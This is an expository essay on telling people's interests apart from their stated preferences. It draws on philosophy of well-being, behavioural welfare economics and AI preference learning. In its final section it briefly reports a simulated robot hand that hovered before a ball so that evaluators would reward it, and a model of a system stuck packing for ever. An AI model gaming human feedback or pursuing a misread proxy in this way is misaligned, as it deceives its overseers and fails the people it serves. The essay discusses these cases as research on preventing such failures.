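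Appealing to implied preferences can replace a person's preferences instead of explaining them. The driver's plans may depend on his staying alive, but he may have weighed the small risk of a crash against daily discomfort and decided not to wear the belt. Unless someone can identify an actual inconsistency, claiming that there must be one is a judgement about how much he ought to value his safety. Goodin goes further in discussing the sadist. He argues that humiliating a person is more satisfying than kicking a dog only because people have a recognised dignity, so the sadist implicitly prefers that public policy should respect human dignity. But the sadist's enjoyment requires only that his victims have dignity to lose, and a policy that protected them from him would frustrate his aim.

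### Wanting something for a reason

On the views described so far, a want counts because of its connection with other wants. Joseph Raz and T. M. Scanlon look instead to people's reasons for wanting things. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that people generally want something because they believe they have a reason to want it. They do not regard the wanting itself as reason enough, and if they are mistaken about the reason, they do not want the desire satisfied. The patient wants antibiotics because she believes they will cure her. If they will not, giving her the pills does not give her even part of what she wanted.

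Scanlon described a common form of desire in similar terms in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A person who desires something in this sense keeps finding her attention drawn to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. So a doctor who wants to understand the request should find out which considerations keep coming to the patient's mind. These might be the interview or a neighbour whose cough turned out to be pneumonia.

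This approach gives an interpreter more specific information than a list of basic desires. "She wants to be healthy" fits all of the patients imagined so far, but "she is afraid that this is what her neighbour had" suggests listening to her chest and telling her that it is clear. The approach also fits the way people explain themselves. *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* discusses the widely held view that when a person acts for a reason, what she does must be intelligible to her.

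But "reason" is ambiguous in much the same way as "interest". The patient's reason for asking was that she thought the pills would cure her, but she may in fact have reason to rest and leave the antibiotics for people who need them. An interpreter has to know what she believed to identify her reason for asking, and what is worth wanting to identify what she has reason to do. Raz and Scanlon both think there are truths about what is worth wanting that do not depend on what she wants. On their view, achieving worthless goals does not make a person's life go better.

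Scanlon had argued that well-being depends on substantive goods, such as friendship and knowledge, and that people desire these things because they see that they are good. Harsanyi objected strongly. He thought that these things are good because people desire them. Friendship, in his view, would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who could not enjoy company, even if they understood that companions could be useful. He also imagined Peter, a gifted young man who becomes a historian when he could have become a mathematician. An observer may say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his job prospects. But if Peter has no wish to choose by intrinsic value, Harsanyi saw no rational way to show that he chose wrongly on the grounds that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable.

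Someone who only wants to know why Peter chose history doesn't need to settle this dispute. Scanlon and Harsanyi could agree that he chose it because human behaviour in past ages fascinates him. They disagree about whether his fascination makes history good for him or is a response to something good about history.

### Interests in other people's good

The patient who wants to protect her elderly father has an interest that is not about herself. Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes two kinds of concern for others, sympathy and commitment. If the thought of other people being tortured makes someone ill, her concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture would make her feel better. If the thought does not make her feel worse off, but she believes torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it, her concern is commitment. Sen pointed out that a person acting from commitment may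 knowingly choose an option that leaves her worse off than another she could have had, so her choices can differ from what is best for her own welfare.

Suppose a different patient has a bacterial infection that will clear up by itself in a week, or in five days with antibiotics. She turns down the antibiotics because she does not want to add to antibiotic resistance. She will never meet anyone who benefits, and she does not expect to feel enough satisfaction to make up for the two extra days of illness. A doctor who assumed that every request serves the patient's own good would conclude that she had not understood the treatment and would explain it again. He can make sense of her preference only once he knows that her interest is in other people's health.

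Interests like hers are awkward for an account of well-being, which has to decide whether they are part of a person's own good. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that excluding some desires from a person's good, as Parfit did with his wish for the stranger's recovery, also allows for knowing self-sacrifice. Someone interpreting the patient's interests does not need to draw that line, because her concern for strangers explains her refusal whether or not it has anything to do with her own good.

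### Objections to full information

Harsanyi's definition and Railton's adviser both require a great deal of knowledge, and critics have argued that nobody could have enough of the right kind. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach unworkable. An adviser who ranks the lives open to someone has to know what each would be like, and for that she may have to live them. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the argument on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways she might do this. She might live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then the earlier lives would affect her experience of the later ones. Someone who remembers years of luxury cannot find out what a simple life is like for a person who has known nothing else. Or she might forget each life before starting the next, but then she would judge each from within, and those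 judgements could contradict one another.

According to the LessWrong outline, a defender could reject the premise that the adviser must never make a mistake. People often make rough comparisons between very different experiences, and a rough ranking may be enough. One commenter added that an account of well-being need not rank every pair of lives. Railton had already allowed for ties, in which several courses of action are equally good for a person.

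Connie Rosati raised two further objections in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), as Norlin (1995) explains in a review. The first is that a person's good must connect with what she can care about, and she may not care what her adviser wants. For example, a tactless woman's adviser needs empathy to understand how much she hurts her friends. If the woman has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may move her no more than an imaginary chocolate-lover's wishes would move someone who hates chocolate. The second is that no such adviser is possible. Appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others requires being a different kind of person than appreciating a life of determined obtuseness does. Someone who could fully appreciate both would have no settled character from which to prefer either.

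Sarch (2010) answers the first objection by arguing against its underlying principle that something can be intrinsically good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, accepts more of Rosati's starting point and treats a person's ideals as part of what motivates her, even when they conflict with her other motives. The tactless woman might wish she were kinder, in which case her adviser would be appealing to something she already cares about. Norlin answers both objections by requiring less knowledge, so that a person's good would depend on what she would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing.

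Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly confronts the desire with the relevant information, represented as vividly as possible. David Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that the same fact can be represented in many ways, which can have different effects on what a person wants. A doctor could convey the risk of resistance with a graph or with a photograph of a child whose infection no drug will cure. Both would be accurate, but they might leave the patient with different preferences, and the facts don't determine which one to use.

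Railton was aware that the process could change what it was supposed to reveal. He compared it to measurement in general, since even asking people to reflect on their preferences can change them. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* gives an extreme example. A man's strongest wish is to die if he ever becomes less intelligent than he was. His adviser shares the wish, imagines descending to the man's level, and concludes that he would want to be dead. This is clearly bad advice, because the man has not declined. The blog post fixes the problem by having the adviser measure decline from the man's actual intelligence rather than from his own.

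Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, asks a more basic question about how the adviser decides what to want for someone else. Her wants for that person may serve her own goals, as when John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. Requiring her to be benevolent makes the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which the adviser was supposed to define. Shemmer concludes that she can justify her advice only where it connects with goals the person already has, or should have given those goals. She can tell a man who is about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin, why he should stop, because he does not want to die. But if he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream and she has found that she prefers vanilla, he has no goal she can use to justify recommending it.

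This is about right as an account of interests, though it seems too strict as an account of benefit. Sobel points out that someone who has never wanted pineapple may still benefit from eating it, if he would love the taste. In the petrol and antibiotics cases, the correction depends on an aim the person already has, whereas no interest in pineapple lay behind anything this person had asked for.

The same difference bears on a challenge that Sobel attributes to David Enoch. It makes sense to check the batteries in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. But if things are good for a person because she desires them, Enoch sees no reason to improve her desires before consulting them. Sobel replies that information gives her a more accurate idea of each option, so that her desires respond to what it would really be like. The patient's doctor has a simpler answer. He corrects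 her belief about antibiotics because she wanted them to work, and whether they work does not depend on what anyone wants.

He also needs very little of the knowledge that these critics consider impossible. He can find out that antibiotics won't get his patient to her interview without living her possible lives or deciding how vividly to represent them. Railton thought that questions about how a limited change in belief would affect someone's wants often have fairly definite answers. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Railton hoped to reach the fully informed adviser by combining many such changes, but admitted that this works only if their order doesn't affect the result. An interpreter who wants to explain one request usually needs to consider only the first few changes.

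### The man who counts blades of grass

The accounts agree about the patient who wants to be well by Friday, because she has a further aim and a false belief about how to achieve it. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined a man who has neither. He supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems, but his only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls considered whether the man might be neurotic, but thought that if there is really no way to change him, the theory had to accept that counting grass is this man's good.

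The table compares him with someone who doesn't want to count grass but would, inexplicably, start wanting to as a result of learning everything about snails.

| Account | He wants to count grass now | He would want to after learning about snails |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | Probably a psychological disturbance, so it does not count | It fits the definition of an informed preference, unless it is spurious |
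| Railton | It counts, if his adviser would still want it for him | It counts, if information may change ultimate ends |
| Goodin | It counts, unless it conflicts with his other wants or he wishes he did not have it | It does not count, since nothing he wants now implies it |
| Raz and Scanlon | It counts only if there is something worthwhile in it | The same |

Harsanyi's verdict on Rawls's grass-counter is in tension with what he said about Peter the historian. He maintained that nobody can fault a person's choice by a standard the person does not share, yet he thought that the more pointless behaviour looks, the more likely it is to come from a disturbance. He can defend this by treating pointlessness as evidence of a disturbance and not as a standard for judging the choice, but then other evidence should be able to outweigh it. Compulsive hand-washers often hate what they are doing. But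 if the grass-counter is calm, has never tried to stop and would be sorry to lose the habit, little suggests a disturbance except that other people cannot see the attraction.

Railton is more willing to accept odd results. He thought some people might be made so that they need unappealing things to flourish, and that it would be wishful thinking to deny it. Observers can still object that such a life lacks moral or aesthetic value. The snail case is harder for him because the adviser's wish has no source in the person as he is. A commenter on the blog post suggested that a defender could accept the result and say that if human psychology really worked like that, counting grass would be in people's interest, but the commenter was unsure what to think of this reply. The reply is strange but possible as a claim about what benefits someone, but false as a claim about what he is trying to secure,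 since he isn't trying to count anything.

An interpreter can ask the man in the park why he counts blades of grass. If he says that counting keeps his mind off a bereavement, his interest is relief, and counting floor tiles in winter would serve it just as well. He may say that he hopes to find a pattern in the numbers, which a statistician could help him test. Or he may say that he just likes to know how many there are. That answer leaves no further aim to uncover, and Raz or Scanlon might conclude that he is wasting his life. They may be right, but that judgement doesn't explain why he is there. Someone could still serve his interest by telling him which lawn the gardeners are about to mow.

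## Do inconsistent choices hide a consistent set of preferences?

The patient who asked for antibiotics made one request, and her doctor could look for the interest behind it. Interpretation is harder when someone wants one thing after lunch and another at five o'clock, although nothing she seems to care about has changed. One of her answers may be a mistake, or she may have no settled preference.

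Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, ran an experiment on this in Amsterdam, offering free snacks to 200 people at workplaces including banks, shops and a hospital. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later. Apples and bananas were the healthy options, and chocolate bars, crisps and savoury nuts were the unhealthy ones. People chose either just after lunch or in the late afternoon, when most would be hungrier, and were promised delivery at one of the same two times. This gave four groups of 50, and the table shows how many in each group chose fruit.

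| | Asked after lunch | Asked in the late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery after lunch | 74% | 56% |
| Delivery in the late afternoon | 44% | 22% |

People who expected to be hungry when their snack arrived chose fruit less often, which makes sense. But the time of asking also mattered. Among people who would receive their snack at the same time of day, those asked in the late afternoon were about 20 percentage points less likely to choose fruit (p < 0.004), even though their hunger that afternoon had no bearing on what they would want a week later.

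Nobody answered at both times of day, so this comparison doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. It suggests only that some people would have answered differently at another hour. The following week, Read and van Leeuwen let everyone choose again, and this time individuals did reverse their choices. Depending on the group, between 62% and 82% of those who had picked fruit now took an unhealthy snack. In every group, no more than 8% of those who had picked an unhealthy snack switched to fruit.

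Read and van Leeuwen explain these reversals with a model in which people count all later satisfaction at a fraction β of its full value. Suppose β is 0.5. Fruit gives a person 25 units of satisfaction when she eats it and 200 afterwards, while chocolate gives her 100 when she eats it and 100 afterwards. If she is choosing what to eat now, chocolate scores 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 and fruit scores 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125. If she is choosing what to eat in a week, all the satisfaction comes later, so she halves all of it, and fruit scores 112.5 and chocolate 100. She therefore plans to eat fruit next week but chooses chocolate when the time comes.

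Results like these are awkward for welfare economists, who usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. They assume that each person has a single consistent ranking of the options, and that irrelevant details, such as the time of day when the person is asked, do not change it. Preference purification is an attempt to keep that assumption by treating some choices as errors and reconstructing the ranking behind them.

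### Two methods of purification

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a cautious method. They rank an option x above an option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They can discard a choice that rests on a demonstrable mistake, such as a false belief about what is on offer, but they keep the rest. Suppose a worker makes two choices about next week's snack:

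- Asked after lunch, she chooses an apple over a chocolate bar.
- Asked in the late afternoon, she chooses a chocolate bar over an apple.

She has chosen each snack when the other was available, so the method ranks neither above the other. That doesn't show she is indifferent. If she were, adding a small coin to the apple should make her choose it every time, but in the late afternoon she might still want the chocolate. The more her choices vary with the circumstances, the more often the method fails to rank her options.

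Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a method that does give a verdict. They intended it mainly for professionals, such as doctors, who decide on behalf of clients. The method starts from prospect theory, a psychological model of how people choose between risky options. In this model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they are now, give losses extra weight, and misweigh probabilities. Bleichrodt and colleagues fit the model to a person's choices and then remove these features. This leaves a utility function, which gives the value of each outcome. They then multiply each value by the outcome's true probability and add up the results, as is standard.

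A simplified example shows what the correction can do. A patient has a chronic illness, and an operation would either cure her or kill her. She says she would accept it only if the chance of a cure were at least 90%. Score death as 0, full health as 1 and life with the illness as *u*. If one takes her answer at face value, *u* is 0.9. But suppose she gives losses 2.25 times as much weight as gains, and leave aside any misweighing of probabilities. From where she is now, a cure is a gain of 1 − *u* and death is a loss of *u*. At the point where she is undecided, the two sides balance:

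0.9 × (1 − *u*) = 2.25 × 0.1 × *u*

This gives *u* = 0.8. Without the extra weight on losses, she should accept the operation whenever the chance of a cure is above 80%. A surgeon who could offer her an 85% chance would therefore recommend it, even though she has said she would refuse.

The recommendation is right only if her extra caution was a distortion. It may have been, but she may instead have thought dying on the operating table was worse than missing a cure, and meant her answer to reflect that. The fitted model describes her caution equally well in both cases. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, objects that purifying choices with prospect theory imposes a neutral attitude to risk on people, although a more cautious attitude can be just as consistent. The snack model raises the same difficulty. If an economist sets β to 1, fruit always wins, by 225 to 200, but only because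 the economist has decided that impatience is an error.

### A rational agent inside a psychological shell

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize the assumption that there is a consistent ranking to recover. They take purifiers to hold that a choice is mistaken if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Purifiers then assume that her choices under those conditions would be consistent. In their view, purifiers in effect picture a perfectly rational agent who knows what the person wants but is trapped inside a psychological shell that interferes with her getting it.

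Some mistakes can be identified without such a picture. Electricity companies often sell the same product at different prices, and a customer who picks a more expensive tariff because the price list confused her has made a mistake. The tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of how she sees them, but apples and chocolate have no such independent ranking. The same is true of coffee mugs in another experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss. Students who had been given a mug typically wanted about $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at about $3.12. It is hard to think of a good reason for so large a difference, but an economist can't infer from this whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers didn't value it highly enough.

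When the philosopher Daniel Hausman defended parts of the approach, the three economists restated their argument in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016). They made three connected criticisms:

- The idea of a hidden true preference adds nothing to the psychological explanation. Hungry people pay more attention to how filling a snack is, which explains why they choose chocolate. Calling one pattern of attention correct and another mistaken explains nothing further.
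- Purifiers define errors as departures from correct reasoning, but they do not describe the reasoning or how it would produce a consistent ranking.
- Correct reasoning may not single out one ranking. If so, a person can choose differently in different contexts without any error of reasoning, even when the context has nothing to do with her interests.

If Infante and colleagues are right, people often have no true preferences to discover. These criticisms therefore go further than the familiar complaint that true preferences are hard to discover.

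Hausman agreed that nobody has an inner rational agent but denied that purification needs one. His example is a man who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thought these ordinary facts about the man were enough to conclude that health and appearance matter more to him than the pleasure of sweets, and that he would prefer fruit to cake if his reasoning had no flaws.

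Infante and colleagues answered by adding detail to the story. They call the man Joe and suppose that he also values small pleasures and thinks a person can be too strict about sticking to resolutions. In the cafeteria, hungry and facing a display of cakes, he weighs all this and chooses cake. Later, in front of the mirror, he notices his waistline and regrets it. But if he had brought too little money for cake and had to settle for fruit, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria. Anyone who says Joe really prefers fruit has to treat his judgment at the mirror as the authority on what he wants. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

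The reply refutes the claim that regret alone reveals a hidden ranking. Hausman could still be right about other such cases, because Infante and colleagues changed the example by giving Joe a considered fondness for cake. Another man might say, even while queuing hungrily at the counter, that he does not want to do what he is about to do. He would then be concerned about his health both at the counter and at the mirror, and an observer would have good reason to treat the cake as a lapse. To tell the two men apart, the observer would have to question both in several settings, since regret expressed only at the mirror would not distinguish them.

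*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* offers a way to describe the second man. It defines values-based preferences as those a person expresses when her choices fit a plan grounded in a stable commitment that matters to her. The proposal covers cases like Joe's, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't cover every choice. Someone with no commitment about snacks, for example, has no such plan to follow.

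Hausman also suggested finding out what people prefer by presenting the options without bias. Infante and colleagues doubt that there is an unbiased way to do this. Someone may pick one of two options when asked to choose between them, but put a higher price on the other when asked to price each. For some kinds of options, the two questions produce systematically different answers, and neither question is obviously fairer.

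### Coherence without an inner agent

A defender of purification can define it without assuming that the consistent ranking already exists in the person. On a coherence account, someone's purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of her whose attitudes fit together, and who otherwise differs from her as little as possible. Whether attitudes fit together depends on how her beliefs, intentions and preferences are related, not on how she arrived at them, so she could become coherent because a friend pointed out a conflict. Thoma also finds it more plausible to see purified preferences as those a person would have if she were rational than as something already inside her.

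The account can make sense of Hausman's example. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that he must choose fruit to do so, and believes that the choice is up to him. Coherence then requires him to intend to choose fruit. If he intends to choose cake instead, replacing that intention with the intention to choose fruit removes the conflict and changes very little else about him.

But Joe could also become coherent by giving up his intention to stay healthy, which is also a single change and would make cake his purified preference. Someone could break the tie by appealing to the general knowledge that health tends to make people's lives better, in line with Hausman's view that preferences are evidence about well-being, not what it consists in. This may be sensible if the aim is to benefit Joe, but knowledge about people in general does not show whether Joe cared more about his health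 or the cake.

It is also unclear how often cases like this involve any incoherence. Few people believe that a single slice of cake will ruin their health. If Joe thinks only that he has to eat well most of the time, he can intend to stay healthy and choose cake today without contradicting himself. Even if he eats cake every day and always means to start eating well tomorrow, the account has nothing to correct unless he has noticed that he isn't eating well most of the time.

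Other problems remain even where there is a clear conflict:

- The idea of changing a person as little as possible needs a way to count attitudes and compare their importance. Someone who believes that there are fewer than nine planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than eleven, and it is not obvious whether this is one belief or two. A deeply held value should perhaps count for more than a passing desire, but the account does not yet include a scale for weighing them.
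- In practice an interpreter can examine only a few of a person's attitudes, and making those coherent could create conflicts with others that she has not looked at.
- People change. If Joe eats cake again tomorrow and stops caring about his health, his attitudes may become coherent in a way that favours cake, and yesterday's advice will be out of date.
- The purified preferences may not be ones that Joe has, so it needs explaining why satisfying them would do anything for him. A defender can reply that they are useful evidence about what is good for him, but that reply depends on the view of well-being just described.

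In a blog post on choosing milk for her coffee, Thoma presents this last point as a dilemma. She argues that if people's true preferences are their actual better judgements, then every departure from them is weakness of will, which is often unrealistic. If they are only the preferences people would have if ideally rational, it is unclear whether they are related in the right way to what people actually want.

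### An impossibility argument

Lecouteux and Ivan Mitrouchev (2022) later gave a more general diagnosis in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*. They identify four axioms that economists use, often without stating them, to infer what is better for a person from what she chooses. They use "context" to mean something that influences her choice but that the theorist considers irrelevant to what is better for her, such as the time of asking in the snack experiment. The table applies the axioms to the worker who chooses an apple when asked after lunch and chocolate when asked later.

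| Axiom | What it requires | What it implies about the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural context-independence | She chooses the same thing in every context | It is false of her |
| Normative individualism | Judgements about what is better for her have to come from her own choices | Either snack could be better, since she chooses each in some context |
| Normative context-independence | What is better for her is the same in every context | One ranking of the snacks holds at both times of asking |
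| Consumer sovereignty | Whatever she chooses in a context is better for her in that context | The apple is better when she answers after lunch, and chocolate when she answers later |

If a person chose the same thing in every context, the axioms wouldn't conflict, and an economist could read what is better for her directly from her choices. But when her choices vary, the last two axioms contradict each other, because consumer sovereignty gives two opposite rankings of the snacks and normative context-independence allows only one. Normative individualism doesn't settle which of these two axioms to give up, because it has no definite implication when her choice between two options changes with the context.

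Purification relies on normative context-independence. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev think there is little to justify this axiom when people's behaviour does depend on context. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* is subtitled "an impossibility result", but it concludes only that a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones "might be impossible". This caution is appropriate. Normative context-independence and consumer sovereignty clash almost by definition, and a purifier can escape the clash by rejecting consumer sovereignty. She then needs some other reason to think that a single ranking exists, and the formal argument doesn't rule one out.

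Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, treat the axioms as values that theorists should state openly. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the conflict by relying only on choices that do not vary. Economists who want to correct people's biases keep the single ranking and give up consumer sovereignty. Sugden keeps consumer sovereignty and wants economists to expand people's opportunities instead of measuring their welfare. Each approach therefore depends on a decision that cannot be derived from people's choices.

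Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would keep normative individualism, and they warn that anyone who defines welfare in advance may violate it. For example, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed measuring how well people are doing by adding up their pleasure and pain from moment to moment. Someone who cares more about having good memories of a holiday than about enjoying each hour of it could reasonably reject that measure of her own life. An economist who applied it to her anyway would be overruling her view of what matters.

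They also propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, which they call consumer autonomy. A theorist should not automatically defer to a person's choice if the person is unaware of something that influenced it and that is irrelevant to what is better for her. In their example, a voter knows the policies of Smith, the politician he supports. He doesn't know that Smith's team has artificially increased Smith's visibility on social media, or that this is affecting his vote. A theorist who wanted to respect the voter would tell him about the influence before treating his choice as authoritative.

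One could easily try the same approach with snacks by telling the workers that people who are hungry now tend to choose more chocolate for next week, and then letting them choose again. But knowledge might not be enough. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev point out that someone can be fully aware of an influence and still wish it didn't affect her, as people with addictions often do. They therefore think that an autonomous choice also requires the person to accept the influence. The theorist also still has to use her own judgement to decide which influences are irrelevant. A worker might think that present hunger is a good guide to what she will enjoy.

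### Interests without a complete ranking

All of this concerns rankings of options, but a person can have clear interests without a complete ranking. Thoma describes someone choosing between three equally priced flats. She wants space, a short commute and nature nearby.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

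If she compares the flats in pairs and prefers whichever does better on more of the three counts, her preferences will form a circle. She prefers D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute, E to D because it is larger and closer to nature, and C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. No ranking from best to worst fits these preferences. Her three interests are clear and stay the same throughout, but she hasn't settled how much of one she would give up for another.

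Thoma is willing to grant that rationality requires a person with circular preferences between flats to resolve them. Otherwise she could lose money for nothing, for instance if an estate agent charged a fee each time she changed her mind. But this requires only that she adopt some consistent ranking, and several may fit her interests equally well. Thoma calls it the "precision fallacy" to infer that because the person ought to have a precise ranking, an economist can work out which one is hers. Until she settles on one, there may be no fact about which flat serves her best. There may still be no such fact afterwards if she settles on one arbitrarily and her underlying desires stay as vague as before.

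Bernheim and Rangel's method sometimes gives no verdict, which Bernheim has treated as a sign of the limits of what economists know. On Thoma's view, the lack of a verdict is sometimes correct, because the person's own wants leave the matter open and more data would not settle it. In her example, skimmed milk is healthier and full-fat milk tastes better, and which one a person takes may depend on the default setting of the coffee machine. It may be indeterminate which serves the person's interests best. But if they consistently choose either one over cream, an office manager stocking the fridge can safely leave out the cream.

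The manager could go further and buy only skimmed milk because she thinks it is healthier. Thoma does not rule out filling the gaps with values like this, but she thinks policy-makers who do so should be open about it and subject to democratic control. They would no longer be deferring to what people want. In the terms used here, the manager would have moved from serving her colleagues' interests to acting for their benefit.

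This supports the idea of stable interests only up to a point. Thoma's notion of a subjective interest covers only what people want for themselves, and she thinks that many basic desires are vague. Someone who wants a tasteful flat may have no exact answer to how many gold door handles would make it tacky. The Amsterdam experiment also did not test whether interests are stable, because it recorded which snacks workers chose but not why. The workers may have cared about their health all along and weighed it differently when they were hungry, or some of them may have temporarily stopped caring about it.

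If the interests do persist, knowing them can help even where no ranking exists. We can use them to rule out options that are worse on every count, such as a flat that is smaller than D, is further from nature and has a longer commute. They may also suggest options that nobody has offered, as the librarian found when she opened a window in the next room. A canteen manager who knows only that a worker switches between apples and chocolate cannot decide which to stock. If he also knows that she wants to look after her heart and not be hungry again before dinner, he could try offering her lentil soup.

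## How can a learning system infer interests from preferences?

A preference-learning system often has only a record of what a person chose. To infer the person's interests from that record, it needs an error model, which is an assumption about how those interests lead to what the person says or does. If the error model doesn't allow for false beliefs, the system will treat a choice based on a false belief as evidence of what the person wants.

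### The usual model of choice

Suppose a traveller says she would rather take a taxi than a bus. The most common error model in AI research gives the probability that she chooses an option *c* as:

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × E[*U*(*c*)])

Here *U* is her utility function, and E[*U*(*c*)] is the utility she can expect from *c*, averaged over the ways it might turn out. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probabilities come from dividing each result by the total for all the options. β sets how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and when β is large she picks the best option almost every time. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this formula Boltzmann rationality and note that researchers have applied it to actions, direct comparisons and even sentences.

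With two options, only the difference in utility matters. If β is 1 and the taxi is better for her by one unit, she prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731. If it is better by two units, the probability is 0.881.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's comparisons between pairs of answers, then fit a score for each answer that makes those comparisons most probable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this as the binary logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices between two options. The fitted scores approximate people's preferences, not the true reward, which nobody observes.

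The formula allows for mistakes, but only random ones, which become rarer as the difference between the options grows. A traveller with a false belief about the bus makes the same mistake every time. Inattention isn't purely random either. As *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out, some comparisons are easy and others take careful reasoning about facts or long-term consequences. If a rater skims a difficult pair and chooses almost at random, the usual model scores the two answers as about equally good. When people's attention varies from one comparison to another, there may be no single set of scores that fits their choices.

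### Why a fitted score takes preferences at face value

Suppose the traveller prefers the taxi, which takes 30 minutes, because she believes the bus takes 60, when it actually takes 20. A system that fits a score to each option from her comparisons will rank the taxi higher regardless of the actual travel times. Giving the system the correct times could make things worse, because she would appear to prefer a 30-minute journey to a 20-minute one, and the system might infer that she likes long rides.

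A score also leaves out why a person values something. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. On his account, the value she places on an outcome is the value it has for its own sake, plus the difference she believes it makes to other things she values. Suppose catching the flu is worth −100 to her, avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine is then worth 6 to her, entirely because she believes it makes the flu less likely. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing to her.

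A utility function records the 6 but not where it came from. A system that also recorded the source could drop the 6 if this year's vaccine didn't work, and could predict that she would also welcome other protection against flu. De Font-Reaulx thinks people make such predictions all the time. He has never seen how a stranger behaves around scorpions, but he is confident that the stranger would rather not have one in his own bedroom, because he can assume that the stranger values his health.

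A system that treats a means as an end can do more damage than one bad recommendation. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study a system that assumes people judge each situation only for itself, when they also judge it partly by what they expect it to lead to. They prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the system has unlimited data, its fitted score for a situation will equal the whole value people place on being there, including everything they expect to follow.

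Their main example has three states, which we can picture as ordinary days, a day of packing and a holiday. Suppose ordinary days are worth 0, packing is worth −1 and the holiday is worth 1,000, but each holiday comes only after about 100 ordinary days. Someone who repeats this cycle averages about 9.8 a day. Suppose a system has learned to give packing a score of 50, because people are always glad to have reached that stage. By the system's scores, repeating the cycle earns about 10.3 a day, while packing every day earns 50. The system will therefore pack for ever, which is the worst possible result for the person it is supposed to help.

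Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly confusing means with ends has this effect if the end is valuable enough and occurs rarely enough. The theorem covers only their three-state example, but they expect similar problems wherever the best outcomes are hard to repeat and an unpleasant means to them is easy to repeat.

### Adding interests and beliefs

To avoid these errors, a system can include two hidden variables in its error model: the person's interest, *I*, and her beliefs about the options, *B*. Each possible interest has its own utility function, and she works out what to expect from an option using her own beliefs:

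P(*c* given *I* and *B*) ∝ exp(β × E*ᴮ*[*Uᴵ*(*c*)])

The system starts with a prior probability for each combination of interest and beliefs. After she answers, Bayes' rule multiplies that prior by the probability of her answer under the combination:

P(*I* and *B* given her answer) ∝ P(her answer given *I* and *B*) × P(*I* and *B*)

To judge an option, the system then averages over the interests she might have, but replaces her beliefs with the facts:

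Value of *c* = sum over *I* of P(*I* given her answers) × *Uᴵ*(*c*, given the facts)

This approach adds probabilities to Harsanyi's correction of Ron's request for the wrong medicine. The system uses her beliefs to interpret what she said and the facts to decide what would serve her.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, apply the same idea to feedback on an AI system's behaviour. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball sometimes only hovered in front of it, but evaluators watching a video thought it had succeeded and rewarded it. If the system had known what they believed, it could have credited their approval to grasping and not to hovering. Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by adding up features they like or dislike. They prove that a system that knows the evaluators' beliefs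 can infer from their feedback how much each feature matters to them, if those beliefs vary enough between examples.

### A worked example

Suppose the system considers two interests the traveller might have, speed and quiet, and gives each a prior probability of 0.5. If she cares about speed, the utility of a journey is minus its length in minutes divided by 30. If she cares about quiet, the utility is 0 for the taxi and −1 for a bus or train. Suppose also that β is 1 and that the system knows she believes the bus takes 60 minutes.

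If her interest is speed, the taxi is worth −1 to her and the bus, as she imagines it, −2. If her interest is quiet, the taxi is worth 0 and the bus −1. Either way the taxi is better by one unit, so she would prefer it with probability 0.731. Her statement therefore doesn't change the probability of either interest.

Suppose she then says she would choose a crowded 15-minute train over the taxi. The train is half a unit better for speed but one unit worse for quiet, so this answer is much more likely if she cares about speed.

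| Her answer | Probability if she wants speed | Probability if she wants quiet | Probability of speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi over bus | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
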